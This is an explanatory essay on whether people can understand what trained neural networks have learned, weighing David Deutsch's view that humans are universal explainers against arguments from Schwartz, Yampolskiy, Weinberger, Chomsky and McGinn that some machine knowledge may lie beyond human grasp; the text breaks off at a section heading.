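# Can People Understand What a Machine Has Learned if It Is Explained Simply Enough?

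## What a machine learns and what there is to explain

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. A person collects examples of a task done correctly, and a training procedure adjusts a very flexible mathematical formula until its outputs match them. The finished program may sort photographs, forecast the weather, play Go or prove theorems, but nobody worked out and wrote down the steps it follows, as a person does in ordinary programming. Philosophers, computer scientists and mathematicians disagree about whether people could understand what such a program has learned if someone explained it well enough.

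### Training, weights and activations

The formula is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The results go to the next layer. A weight is a number that sets how much one neuron's output counts in the next neuron's sum.

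Before training, the weights are random and the outputs are useless. Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the standard training procedure in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Each training example pairs an input with its correct answer, such as a picture of an animal with the animal's name. The network produces an output, and a loss function measures how wrong it is, for instance by squaring the difference between the output and the correct answer. An algorithm based on gradient descent then calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the loss. If raising one weight by 0.01 would raise the loss by 0.002, the slope is 0.2. The algorithm multiplies this slope by a small step size, say 0.05, and lowers the weight by the result, 0.01. It adjusts all the other weights in the same way, then repeats the process many times with more examples. Finally, engineers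 try the network on a test set of examples they kept out of training, and if it does well, they usually put it to use.

No step in this loop requires or produces a rule. Only the weights change, so whatever the network learns from the data has to end up in them. Older AI worked differently. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of expert systems such as Cyc, which have a store of explicit statements. Such a system answers "Paris" to a question about the capital of France by looking up a statement to that effect, which a programmer with access can find and read. A neural network has no such store. Its weights jointly determine how it processes every input, and single weights generally do not match single rules. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), engineers design the rules of training and leave the behaviour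 to emerge. This report uses the term "learned pattern-based reasoning" for the way a trained system gets from input to output using regularities it picked up from data rather than rules a person wrote.

The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every input. Activations are the outputs of the neurons in the middle of the network. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a chatbot's activations as the long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out. Researchers can record all of these numbers, but understanding them is much harder.

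### One loan, two ways of deciding

Suppose a bank decides on small loans by a rule three lines long:

- Refuse anyone who missed a payment in the past year.
- Refuse anyone whose monthly repayment would be more than a third of their monthly income.
- Approve everyone else.

Anna earns €2,400 a month and asks for a loan with repayments of €900 a month. The bank turns her down because the repayments would exceed €800, a third of her income. The clerk can tell her why and what would have changed the answer.

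Suppose the bank replaces the rule with a network trained on records of old loans. The network takes in twenty facts about each applicant, passes them through two layers of 64 neurons and puts out one score between 0 and 1. That makes 20 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 = 5,440 weights, leaving aside the constant that each neuron also adds. Anna's score is 0.46, below the cut-off of 0.5, so the bank turns her down again.

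The clerk can print out every weight. With a calculator and ten seconds for each multiplication, the clerk could redo Anna's case in about fifteen hours, arrive at 0.46, and confirm every step, but would still have no explanation to give her. For example, one neuron in the first layer multiplies her income by 0.41. Although this weight is positive, it can raise one applicant's score and lower another's, because the neuron feeds 64 others through some positive weights and some negative ones, and any of those 64 may output zero because of the applicant's other nineteen facts.

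Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, draw the same contrast with data on Portuguese school pupils. Their simple model predicts a pupil's mathematics grade as 10.46 plus 0.77 for every point by which the pupil's grade in Portuguese is above average. Both numbers are meaningful, since 10.46 is the predicted grade of a pupil who is average in Portuguese and 0.77 is the strength of the link between the two subjects. Their three-layer network cuts the average squared error on the test set from 16.0 to 8.9. This comparison favours the network, which had all the recorded facts about each pupil, while the simple model had only one. In the network, the effect of a high value for any one weight on the predicted grade depends on all the rest of the network.

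A system like this is opaque in the sense that a person can inspect its workings and still not learn why it gives the outputs it does. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that a network is fully transparent mathematically, since every weight is visible, but argues that we lack an intelligible reading of the mathematics. The loan network is also tiny compared with Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in full in July 2026 for anyone to download. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, puts the number of weights at 2.8 trillion, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that the files total 1.56 terabytes. Someone reading one weight a second would need almost 89,000 years to read them all.

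A simple rule can match a network's output without describing how the network produces it. Suppose the network agrees with the old three-line rule on 97 applicants out of 100. If the clerk gave Anna that rule as the reason, it might be only a plausible story that fits the output, whereas a faithful explanation has to describe what the system in fact did. Budding gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. It may behave exactly as if it followed the rule "pointy ears mean cat, floppy ears mean dog", and also exactly as if it followed a rule about slitted and round pupils. Ordinary pictures fit both rules, so they can't be used to tell which one describes the network. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils could separate them, but the rule that fit would still describe only the network's behaviour, without identifying anything inside it that causes that behaviour.

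A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment, and the customer asked for an explanation. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the customer is entitled to know which personal data were used in the decision and how, and handing over the algorithm is not enough. The commentary *Explaining Credit Scores* adds that a detailed account of every step is not enough either. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have led to a different result. The clerk can do that for Anna by running the network again with a repayment of €750 and seeing whether the score passes 0.5. This may be the best available answer for her purposes, but it is a lossy explanation, one that is shorter than what it explains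 because it leaves something out. In this case it leaves out nearly everything that happened between her application and the score.

### The pattern, the computation and the result

"Understanding the machine" can mean understanding the pattern it found in the world, such as which borrowers repay and why. It can also mean understanding the computation inside it that turns twenty facts into 0.46, or understanding a result it produced, such as a move in a game or a proof. People can understand any one of these without understanding the others.

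Duede describes a case in which mathematicians used a neural network to find a pattern, though the network itself stayed opaque. They suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic descriptions of knots but had no clear idea what it was. So they trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the knot's signature, from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so a link very likely existed. They then checked which measurements mattered most to the network's accuracy, and three stood out. From those three they formed a conjecture, and they went on to prove a theorem by ordinary mathematics. They needed to know which inputs the network depended on, but not what it did with them, and the proof does not rely on the network.

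People can also understand something about a machine's computation without learning about the things it classifies. Budding recounts how Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier that was good at recognising horses was responding to a watermark, which all the horse pictures in the training set carried. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the test had not exposed the problem. The researchers learned something about a set of photographs but nothing about horses.

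A reader can follow a proof line by line without having seen any of the weights of the system that found it. A person can also understand a computation fully and still not understand its result. A program that plays a game by trying every continuation to the end uses a method that a child can follow, yet it may produce a winning move that no expert can explain. With weather forecasts, people often have the result and very little else. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* cites a set of 32 networks whose forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European weather model, although their makers had used almost no scientific knowledge about the weather. Anyone can understand a forecast of rain from such a system without understanding why it will rain.

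People in this debate often switch from one of these objects to another. A mathematician who has read a machine's proof concludes that people can understand what machines know, while an engineer looking at unreadable weights concludes that they can't. They may both be right, since one is talking about a result and the other about a computation. Freiesleben and colleagues find a similar confusion in research on interpreting models, which they think often fails to distinguish checking the model from learning about the world. Some disagreement remains even when the objects are kept separate. The philosopher Emily Sullivan has argued that scientists' poor understanding of networks does not limit how well they can understand the world by using them. Räz and Beisbart (2022) reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that at present it does. In his later paper, Beisbart tries to reconcile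 the two views. He argues that networks very likely provide understanding if this covers any use from which scientists infer something about the world, but that they typically do not if the network has to supply an essential part of the explanation, as a theory would.

### Opacity about outputs and opacity about training

People who call a network a black box sometimes mean they cannot tell why an input leads to an output. Stein and Raidl call this prediction opacity, and they separate it from learning opacity, which is not understanding how the weights develop during training.

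Learning opacity is a little surprising, because the training procedure is about as open as anything in computing. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first course often have to write parts of it themselves. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) say that the code for a network that can learn to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines. They say that they and their students understand those lines, but they do not understand how the millions of weights produced by training distinguish a cat from a dog.

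But knowing the procedure, and even watching every update, does not explain why training went the way it did. Stein and Raidl trace this to properties that networks in training share with complex systems in nature. Small differences in the random starting weights can grow into large ones. Each update changes the network, and the changed network's errors then determine the next update. The course of training also depends heavily on the particular data. Training could not work as it does without these properties, so Stein and Raidl suspect some opacity will never go away.

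Even if they are right about that, outputs may still be explainable. Anyone can work out the outputs of a two-weight network on paper. But if training adjusted those weights a million times, on examples in a random order that nobody recorded, no one can say why they settled at 0.31 and −1.4. Conversely, Anna could not find the reason for her refusal in a complete log of how the bank trained its network. The dispute over whether people can understand what machines know is mostly about prediction opacity.

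### What people know and cannot say

People are opaque too, including to themselves. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi built a theory of knowledge on this, and called what people know but cannot put into words tacit knowledge. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but usually cannot say how, or gives a wrong explanation and cycles just as well. The same is true of recognizing faces. Polanyi (1962) observed in *Tacit Knowing* that any description of a friend will fit millions of strangers, yet one could pick out the friend from all of them at a glance. The British police of the time kept a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but even that gave the police only one clue among others.

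So it may seem unfair to demand more of machines. The publisher Tim O'Reilly replied to an article about the inscrutability of deep learning that he did not know how he caught a ball either. KMWorld's *Deep learning and ignorance* accepts this point for catching balls, but not for the kind of knowledge that people state and build on together. If a date in a history book matters enough, someone can trace it to its sources. With a network there may be no way to check, because no brain can hold thousands of variables at once. This difference is real, but a network is more open than a brain in another respect, because people can print out its connections and cannot do the same for a brain.

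Polanyi's evidence also shows that people sometimes cannot state what they know even though it can be stated. In one group of experiments he describes, people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came just before an electric shock. They learned to expect the shock after the right syllables but named the wrong ones when asked. The syllables were easy enough to notice once someone had identified them, and in a related experiment some people worked out the pattern and deliberately avoided the shocks. But Polanyi did not think that all tacit knowledge could be put into words. He argued that any instruction leaves a gap, which pupils have to close by discovering for themselves something the teacher could not tell them.

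### The question

The question is whether every pattern, computation or result that a trained system learns or produces has a faithful explanation that a person could come to understand, given enough simplification, time and help.

People who answer this question differently tend to disagree on four points. The first is what counts as understanding, and in particular whether it is enough to follow an explanation or whether one must also be able to use it on new cases. The second is whether working memory, the small store in which a person holds and relates items while thinking, limits what anyone can grasp. The third is whether a person who has understood every one of many small steps has understood the whole. The fourth is whether every explanation can be made simpler and stay faithful, or whether past a certain point it can only get shorter by losing what mattered.

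## The view that people can understand anything that can be explained

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded quantum computing, gives the most optimistic answer to this question. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be explained. If he is right, a machine may have found things that nobody understands yet, but people could come to understand any explanation it has.

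Deutsch argues against the astronomer Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online forum discussion, quotes a passage in which Deutsch considers two things Rees might mean. The first is that human brains are too slow or have too little memory, in which case computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. The second is that human brains have a different kind of limit, which no extra speed or memory would overcome. Deutsch thinks this amounts to claiming that the world cannot be explained, and he likens it to an appeal to the supernatural.

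### From universal computers to universal explainers

The full argument has four steps, and they are not equally secure:

1. A single simple kind of computer can run every program that any other computer can run. This is a theorem.
2. A person with enough time and paper can run any program by hand. This follows almost at once, because the basic instructions are so simple.
3. Thinking is a kind of computation. This is a conjecture with strong support from physics.
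4. The ability to create and grasp explanations is universal too, so a being that has it at all can reach every explanation. This is a conjecture with much less support.

On this view, minds differ in speed and memory but not in what they can eventually understand. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could think about anything a person can. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, and that technology can make up for differences in speed and memory.

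The theorem goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 described a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite list of instructions. He proved that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape carries a description of that machine. Other logicians had defined computation differently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* recounts their surprise when all the definitions turned out to cover the same functions. The Church–Turing thesis goes a little further, holding that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation a person could do by following a definite method. Nobody can prove this in the ordinary way, because "definite method" is an informal idea, but few people doubt it. The encyclopedia's entry on *The Church-Turing Thesis* warns that writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand it. The thesis is about what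 people can do by following a method, and it leaves open whether all thinking consists of following one.

So Deutsch needs a claim about physics as well. In an essay for the Oxford Martin School (2012), he writes that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything physical objects do, including brains, in as much detail as anyone likes. He holds that this principle follows from the known laws of physics. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) is less sure. It suggests that Deutsch's proof in the 1980s was of the universality of quantum computation, which uses a broader notion of computation than Turing's. *Quantized* says physicists might one day deduce the principle from the laws of physics. It adds that counting quantum computers as computers does not change which physical processes a computer can simulate. The doubt about the proof may therefore not matter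 much here.

The claim about explanation is much more speculative, and Deutsch words it cautiously. He calls it his "guess" that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and he "tentatively" assumes there are no levels in between. His reason is that the relevant abilities seem to have arrived in humans in one jump. He compares this to the history of numerals. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, whereas ten digits and a rule about position are enough for every whole number. But that system is universal only for whole numbers, and fractions need something extra. Nobody has shown that any one set of mental abilities is enough to understand everything that can be explained, or that people have such a set.

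Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but their failure isn't supernatural and doesn't make the theory inexplicable. The charge of supernaturalism therefore doesn't show that people can understand anything that can be explained.

Deutsch also argues that people could add any special hardware that aliens or AGIs have for certain concepts. In the interview *David Deutsch*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that such hardware could only be another computer. In a brain, it would exchange electrical signals and chemicals with the parts around it, so an artificial device that produced the same signals would do the same job, and surgeons could give one to a person who lacked it. This may be true, but a person who needs an implant to grasp a concept could not grasp it without one. With that much help, a chimpanzee could understand quantum theory too. Deutsch accepts this, and guesses that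 someone could in principle give an ape a fully human intellect by changing its neurons.

### Egan's threshold

The science fiction writer Greg Egan holds a similar view. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he says that humans have already crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any other being that has mastered abstract reasoning. He says that if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, his 1988 Amiga 500 could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time. He suspects that minds are much the same, and that other beings past the threshold may think faster or have more facts to hand but use the same general-purpose tools. With enough patience and "a very large notebook", he says, people could understand whatever a billion-year-old civilization had to tell them.

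One reader of the interview replied by comparing two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka. They run on the same hardware, yet Rybka is about 400 rating points stronger, so it would score about ten points for every one Chessmaster scored. Two minds could likewise both be universal computers and differ greatly in what they understand, because Turing's theorem is about which programs a machine could run, not which one it is running.

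The same reader also gave some of the best evidence for Egan's view by pointing out that Einstein managed to explain all his ideas to people who could not have thought of them themselves. Following an explanation is easier than finding it. But the reader made an exception for people who are "too stupid", and added that this was sort of the point.

### Feynman's first-year lecture

If Einstein could explain his discoveries to other physicists, perhaps experts can eventually explain any discovery to beginners. People often credit the physicist Richard Feynman with saying that you do not yet understand something if you cannot explain it in a first-year lecture.

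Goodstein (1989) gives a first-hand account of the story behind the maxim in *Richard P. Feynman, Teacher*. He recalls asking Feynman, his colleague at Caltech, why particles with spin one-half obey Fermi-Dirac statistics, which in simple terms means that no two electrons can be in the same state. Feynman said he would prepare a freshman lecture on it. A few days later he reported that he couldn't reduce it to that level, and said, "That means we really don't understand it." Broyles's *Derivation of the Pauli exchange principle* quotes a similar admission from Feynman's published lectures. By "we" Feynman presumably meant physicists. He took the failure as a sign that physicists had more to learn about this rule, but that doesn't imply that every subject can eventually be made simple.

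In 1986 Feynman did present an elementary proof, essentially one that Broyles had published ten years earlier. It uses the wave function, which assigns a number to each arrangement of the particles. The squared size of that number gives the probability of finding the arrangement. Two identical particles whose spins point the same way can be swapped by moving each through half a circle around the point midway between them. This also rotates each particle's spin, which multiplies the wave function by e^(iπs) for a particle of spin *s*. The two rotations together multiply it by e^(2πis), or (−1)^(2s), which is −1 for spin one-half. But swapping identical particles leaves the physical situation unchanged, so the wave function for "a here, b there" must be minus the wave function for "b here, a there". If both particles were in the same state, the wave function would have to equal its own negative.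 It would therefore be zero, and so would the probability of finding them in that state.

A good undergraduate can follow this. But in a 1998 review, Duck and Sudarshan objected that the proof needs evidence that the wave functions before and after the swap are identical. They concluded that the rule is easy to state but not to understand or prove. Broyles wrote his later paper to answer them. More than twenty years after the simple version first appeared, specialists still disagreed about whether it left out the hard part.

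Not everyone in Feynman's first-year course kept up. He began teaching it to nearly 200 students in 1961 and continued with the same class the next year. Gerry Neugebauer, who wrote the homework problems, remembered student attendance dropping alarmingly while faculty and graduate students filled the empty seats. Former students later told Goodstein that the course had been the experience of a lifetime, but Goodstein thinks it mainly benefited other physicists.

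### People who never learn quantum computing

Patel asked Deutsch whether people with very low literacy could learn about quantum computing. By Patel's account, 21 to 24% of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, which means they can't find the expiry date on a driver's license or add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said they could. He accepts that severe brain damage is a hardware limit, but says that when so many people are affected, the cause is definitely software, meaning the ideas and skills a brain has acquired or started out with. His example is Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want that enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate, and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Someone who thinks in terms of pride and fear rather than logic would have to learn much of a new culture before learning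 about quantum computing.

Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, which is easier to explain by hardware. Deutsch replied that software can also be genetic and still be changeable, and that parents might be responding to some unidentified trait that twins share. That is possible, but he had no particular trait in mind, and Patel's explanation seems simpler. The twin data can't settle the matter, though, because Deutsch's claim sets no limit on how long learning may take, so a person who would need 300 years of lessons to learn quantum computing still counts as able to learn it.

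Deutsch's answer to differences in speed and memory is that people can speed up their own thinking with any technology that is faster than the brain. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily. Deutsch also thinks that people don't use all the memory they have. He pointed out that while talking to Patel, he wasn't using his knowledge of how to drive or play the piano. That point is about long-term memory, so it doesn't help if the limit is working memory, as another of Egan's readers suggested. This reader argued that to grasp a complex relationship, a person has to model many parts of it at once, which is different from working through tasks one after another.

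### The person with the pencil

Egan's notebook is open to an objection that the philosopher John Searle made famous in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the ones it prescribes and passes them back. His answers are so good that the people outside think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle wanted to show that running a program is not enough to make a computer understand. His example is at least as strong an objection to the idea that people could understand a machine by running its program with a pencil. The clerk who spent fifteen hours recalculating Anna's loan score was in much the same position as the man in the room.

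Several people in the forum discussion make this point. One mentions the Ackermann function, which has a very short definition but whose values soon become too large to write out. With unlimited time and paper, this person could probably compute one of those values but would still have nothing to say about the result. Another, thinking back to kindergarten, says that a child of that age could learn to manipulate the symbols of logic but would not know what the exercise was for and could not work out the rules again after forgetting them.

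A standard reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Perhaps it does, but Deutsch and Egan's claim is about people. Even if the clerk, the calculator and the 5,440 weights together understand the loan decision, Anna still doesn't know why she was refused. Deutsch likes to quote Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. But Einstein, as someone in the discussion noted, took the important points from the paper back into his head and could reason further with them, while the clerk gets back only the number 0.46.

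Deutsch has a better reply available, since he never equated running a program with understanding it. He thinks people understand things by guessing at explanations and criticizing the guesses, and he treats this ability as universal in its own right. I find no inconsistency in that position, but it changes what the theorem can contribute to his argument.

The theorem shows that a person could carry out the computations of any other mind, given enough time and paper, but not that the person would understand them. The claim about understanding depends entirely on the conjecture about explanation. Deutsch's 2012 essay mentions Searle but responds to a different argument, that programs are only the latest metaphor for minds, after steam engines and telegraphs.

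### Finite minds

Turing's universal machine has an endless tape, but brains and laptops have finite memory, so infinitely many programs will not fit in any one of them. One participant in the forum discussion concludes that limits of quantity amount to limits of quality, since a mind cannot entertain a theory that is too big for it. The participant adds that nobody can wipe and reload a brain, so people may be stuck with built-in structures such as the innate grammar that Noam Chomsky proposed. This second worry is close to what philosophers call cognitive closure, a mind's built-in inability to grasp some truth, whatever the effort or help.

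Another participant replies that people can create more memory whenever they need it. Deutsch admits that there are limits of size. He told Patel that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer to solve than the age of the universe. He also accepts that the universe may have room for only a finite amount of computation. But he denies that human minds have a lower limit of their own.

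This is a fair answer to the complaint that nobody has an endless tape, but it helps little with a network as large as Kimi K3, whose weights nobody could read through in a lifetime. The sensible course is to look for a shorter, higher-level explanation, as people explain a storm without following every molecule of air. But the universality of computers does not guarantee that a faithful one exists, and some objects have no exact description much shorter than themselves.

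### What the view predicts about machine knowledge

Deutsch's claim covers only what can be explained, so it matters whether he thinks a trained network contains explanations. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview by the Dutch research organization TNO, he said that AI could explain itself in terms that humans understand. A program that diagnosed cancer, for example, could indicate which X-ray it had used and what it had detected there. But he did not think that AI's discovery of new antibiotics involved explanatory knowledge. He said the AI matched chemical properties with the properties of cells or bacteria, whereas physicists who find a new law discover the concepts behind it.

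So his view predicts that people can produce an explanation of every pattern, if necessary by inventing it themselves, as the mathematicians did after using their network to identify three measurements of knots. It does not predict that researchers will find every explanation somewhere in the weights. People should also be able to understand why a result such as a proof holds if they work on it long enough. Research on the computation inside a network should never reach a point beyond which nothing more can be explained.

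Deutsch believes a machine that created explanations would be a person. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him whether a model that worked out quantum gravity and explained its thinking would count as an AGI. Deutsch thought it would, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. His theory implies that people could then learn quantum gravity from the machine.

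If this view is right, people fail to understand what a machine has learned only because they lack time, background knowledge, interest or storage, and they should make progress when they get more of what they lack. It would count against Deutsch's view if capable people with full access and good tools worked for decades on some kind of pattern and got nowhere, while machines went on using it successfully.

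Even then he could answer that they needed more time. He told Patel that his view is a philosophical theory which no experiment could refute, and that anyone who proposes a limit has to explain why it exists. He accepts such an explanation in mathematics, where almost all propositions are undecidable. But he says that if a law of physics contained an undecidable function, physicists could still name the function and study its properties, even though they couldn't calculate its values. To challenge him on his own terms, a critic would need a comparable argument that some explanations cannot be made short enough for a person to take in.

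## The view that some of what machines know is beyond us

Few of Deutsch's opponents have tried to give such an argument. Most argue by analogy with other animals. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, points out that nobody expects us to teach calculus to a cat, and asks why we should expect machines to explain things to us. He rejects the maxim that you don't understand an idea unless you can explain it to a child. On an evolutionary timescale, he says, a child and a Nobel laureate have the same cognitive capacity, so teaching a child is nothing like teaching a different kind of mind.

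### Top quarks and cats

Schwartz's main example is the top quark, a particle that decays so quickly that physicists have to recognize it from the shower of other particles it leaves. They traditionally look in the shower for signs of a W boson, because they know from theory that a top quark produces one. A neural network that learns from simulated showers, without any of this theory, does significantly better. Physicists have tried to find out why by extracting a few meaningful measurements from the network, hoping that these would work just as well if combined properly. According to Schwartz, the network always does better than the measurements alone. He thinks its power lies in this margin, which he expects to grow.

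But he doesn't know what the margin consists of. It could be a concept that no human can form, or thousands of small corrections, each easy to understand but too dull to bother with. Schwartz leans towards the first. He says physicists value symmetries because symmetries make the laws simpler for people, and that electromagnetic fields behave the same whether or not anyone knows about relativity. A machine might have little use for symmetries and rely on more powerful concepts, which "may never be understandable to human beings".

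He advises physicists to give up hope of understanding AI in human terms and to admire it, as people admire athletes and artists who can do what they can't. He looks forward to reading AI's research papers and watching them advance beyond what he can understand. That is an odd thing to look forward to, because a paper isn't much use if no physicist can follow it, whereas physicists can use a network to find top quarks without understanding how it works.

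Schwartz also compares brains and language models by size, counting about 10 trillion synapses (the connections between nerve cells) in a cat's brain, 100 trillion in a human brain, and 540 billion weights in PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. He estimated that such models were growing tenfold every year and would pass the human brain in size by the end of the decade. Models of known size have grown much more slowly. Kimi K3 came out four years after PaLM and is only about five times as large. By this count it is still much smaller than a cat's brain, yet it can do calculus, so the number of connections is a poor guide to whether one mind can explain things to another.

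### Two impossibility claims

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tries to prove two claims about advanced AI. The first, which he calls unexplainability, is that such a system could not accurately explain some of its decisions. The second, which he calls incomprehensibility, is that people would not understand some of the accurate explanations it could give.

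Yampolskiy argues for unexplainability with a loan network much like Anna's. In Mind Matters' *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI*, a version of the paper for general readers, the network uses a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all the facts and weights is just a copy of the network, while one that gives only the one or two facts that mattered most leaves out at least 98 others that could have changed the decision. He supports this with a theorem that no method can shorten every possible file without losing information.

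This argument would rule out explanations we ordinarily accept. Yampolskiy requires an explanation to be "100% accurate", and by that standard nobody has ever explained a storm. The bank's small network, with its twenty facts, would be as unexplainable as a superintelligence. Elsewhere he requires only that an explanation keep all the information relevant to the decision. That is more sensible, but he doesn't show that nearly everything in the network is relevant, as his argument would then require.

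Yampolskiy's argument for incomprehensibility starts from the idea that a perfect explanation would be a proof that the decision was right. A chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. But some proofs are too long for anyone to read, and others may be too hard. He notes that universities expect more ability for more demanding subjects. Students aiming for the mathematical sciences average 163 on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American graduate school admissions test, while those aiming for history average 148. He infers that if a concept required an IQ above 250, no human could grasp it, because nobody has ever scored that high.

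That is true, but it doesn't show that any such concepts exist. IQ scores rank people against one another and don't measure the difficulty of ideas. The averages describe the people who apply to study mathematics, not the minimum ability needed to study it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) sets out Yampolskiy's proposal to measure an algorithm's complexity by the minimum intelligence needed to design it or to understand it. These two amounts can differ greatly, since people can understand Einstein's work without being able to produce it themselves.

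He also appeals to Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof. If each decision corresponds to a statement and each explanation to a proof, some decisions have no explanation. But any decision a machine has made came from a computation, and someone could write down every step. Yampolskiy himself says that his way of matching decisions with statements need not preserve their meaning. His second claim doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem, because a complete record of the steps may be of no use to anyone.

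### A world without short rules

David Weinberger, a former philosophy professor who writes about technology, thinks the difficulty lies more in the world than in the human mind. His Aeon essay *Our world is a black box* describes how programmers used to make computers read handwritten digits by telling them that a 1 is an upright line and an 8 is a small circle on top of a larger one. Such programs misread a lot of real handwriting. Developers who use machine learning let the system find statistical relationships among the pixels, without telling it anything about shapes.

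Weinberger thinks this works because the system doesn't have to reduce the examples to a few principles that people can understand. It can use any number of weak connections, including some that hold only in special circumstances. He imagines a pattern of veins in the retina that predicts arthritis, but only if fifty other facts in the patient's health record have particular values, and those fifty can change depending on how they interact. A doctor could not memorize this as a rule and apply it to the next patient, but would have to run the network again.

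Weinberger (2023), in *A Plea for Inexplicability*, concludes that the world is "the ultimate black box". When people complain that machine learning works but nobody knows how, he would like them to notice that it works. In his view, a model that works has found something true, and sometimes this is too complex to explain. In KMWorld's *AI's new type of knowledge*, he connects this with Stephen Wolfram's observation that the only way to learn what some simple rules produce is to run them.

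A model's success is weak evidence that what it learned is complex, though. The image classifier that recognized horses also worked, at least on its makers' test pictures, but it relied on a watermark. The mathematicians who studied knots began with an opaque network and ended with three measurements and a theorem. Weinberger accepts that some models seem inexplicable only because nobody has found the explanation yet. He also supports research on making models interpretable, and he regards explanations as tools that need only be accurate enough for the job. So he is making the fairly modest claim that some patterns may have no short and accurate description. If so, a being more intelligent than humans would not find one either.

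Other patterns may have an explanation that isn't worth the cost of finding it. Suppose a supermarket uses a network to decide how many lettuces each branch should order. A clever employee might be able to work out in six months why the network ordered 140 for one branch on a wet Thursday, but the supermarket would get very little for six months' wages. Most people don't understand physics either, but thousands of specialists have spent years learning it and can explain it to one another, which nobody is going to do for lettuce orders.

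Much of machine learning is more like the lettuce example than like physics, so most of what machines learn may go unexplained even if Deutsch is right about what people could understand. But companies may underestimate the value of an explanation. Finding that the horse classifier relied on a watermark, for example, gave people a good reason not to trust it with other photographs.

### Problems and mysteries

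In 1975 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they can't. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, calls the existence of such mysteries a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that enable people to grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he sees no reason why minds should be different. In *The Secrets of Words*, Chomsky and Moro discuss his favourite example. Rats can learn quite complicated mazes, but they can never learn one that requires a right turn at every prime number, because they don't have the concept of a prime number and there is no way to give it to them.

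Deutsch thinks the search for better explanations can go on for ever. Chomsky replies that even if the search is infinite, it may still have limits, just as English contains infinitely many sentences and none of them are Greek. He is right about that, but people who speak English can learn Greek, so the comparison doesn't show that there is any theory people couldn't learn. Chomsky's own candidates for permanent mysteries include free choice and the creative use of language, though he says only that they "could be" permanent.

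The philosopher Colin McGinn is much more definite. *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) defines a mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if that mind can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. McGinn argues that human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that this property exists and is perfectly natural. But he says that people who look inward find only their experiences, not how these depend on the brain.

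Daniel Dennett objected to comparisons with animals because a dog can't even understand the question of whether there is a largest prime number, whereas people can ask questions and improve them. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who moderated the debate, reports this in The Conversation's *Human intelligence*. McGinn had already described a mind that could understand a question without being able to answer it. This mind forms all its ideas by copying what it perceives, so it can never conceive of atoms. It might still notice that the behaviour of matter needs explaining, but it would be baffled for ever. McGinn's example is imaginary, but it shows that the position is coherent.

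His reason for thinking people can't understand consciousness doesn't apply to machines. He believes people understand things by breaking them into simple elements and working out the laws by which these combine, and that consciousness can't be understood this way. But anyone can break a neural network into simple elements, as the clerk did with a calculator. If people can't understand what the network does, the reason must be something else, such as the number of elements or the lack of any useful concepts between a single weight and the final output.

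### Tools, metaphors and other people

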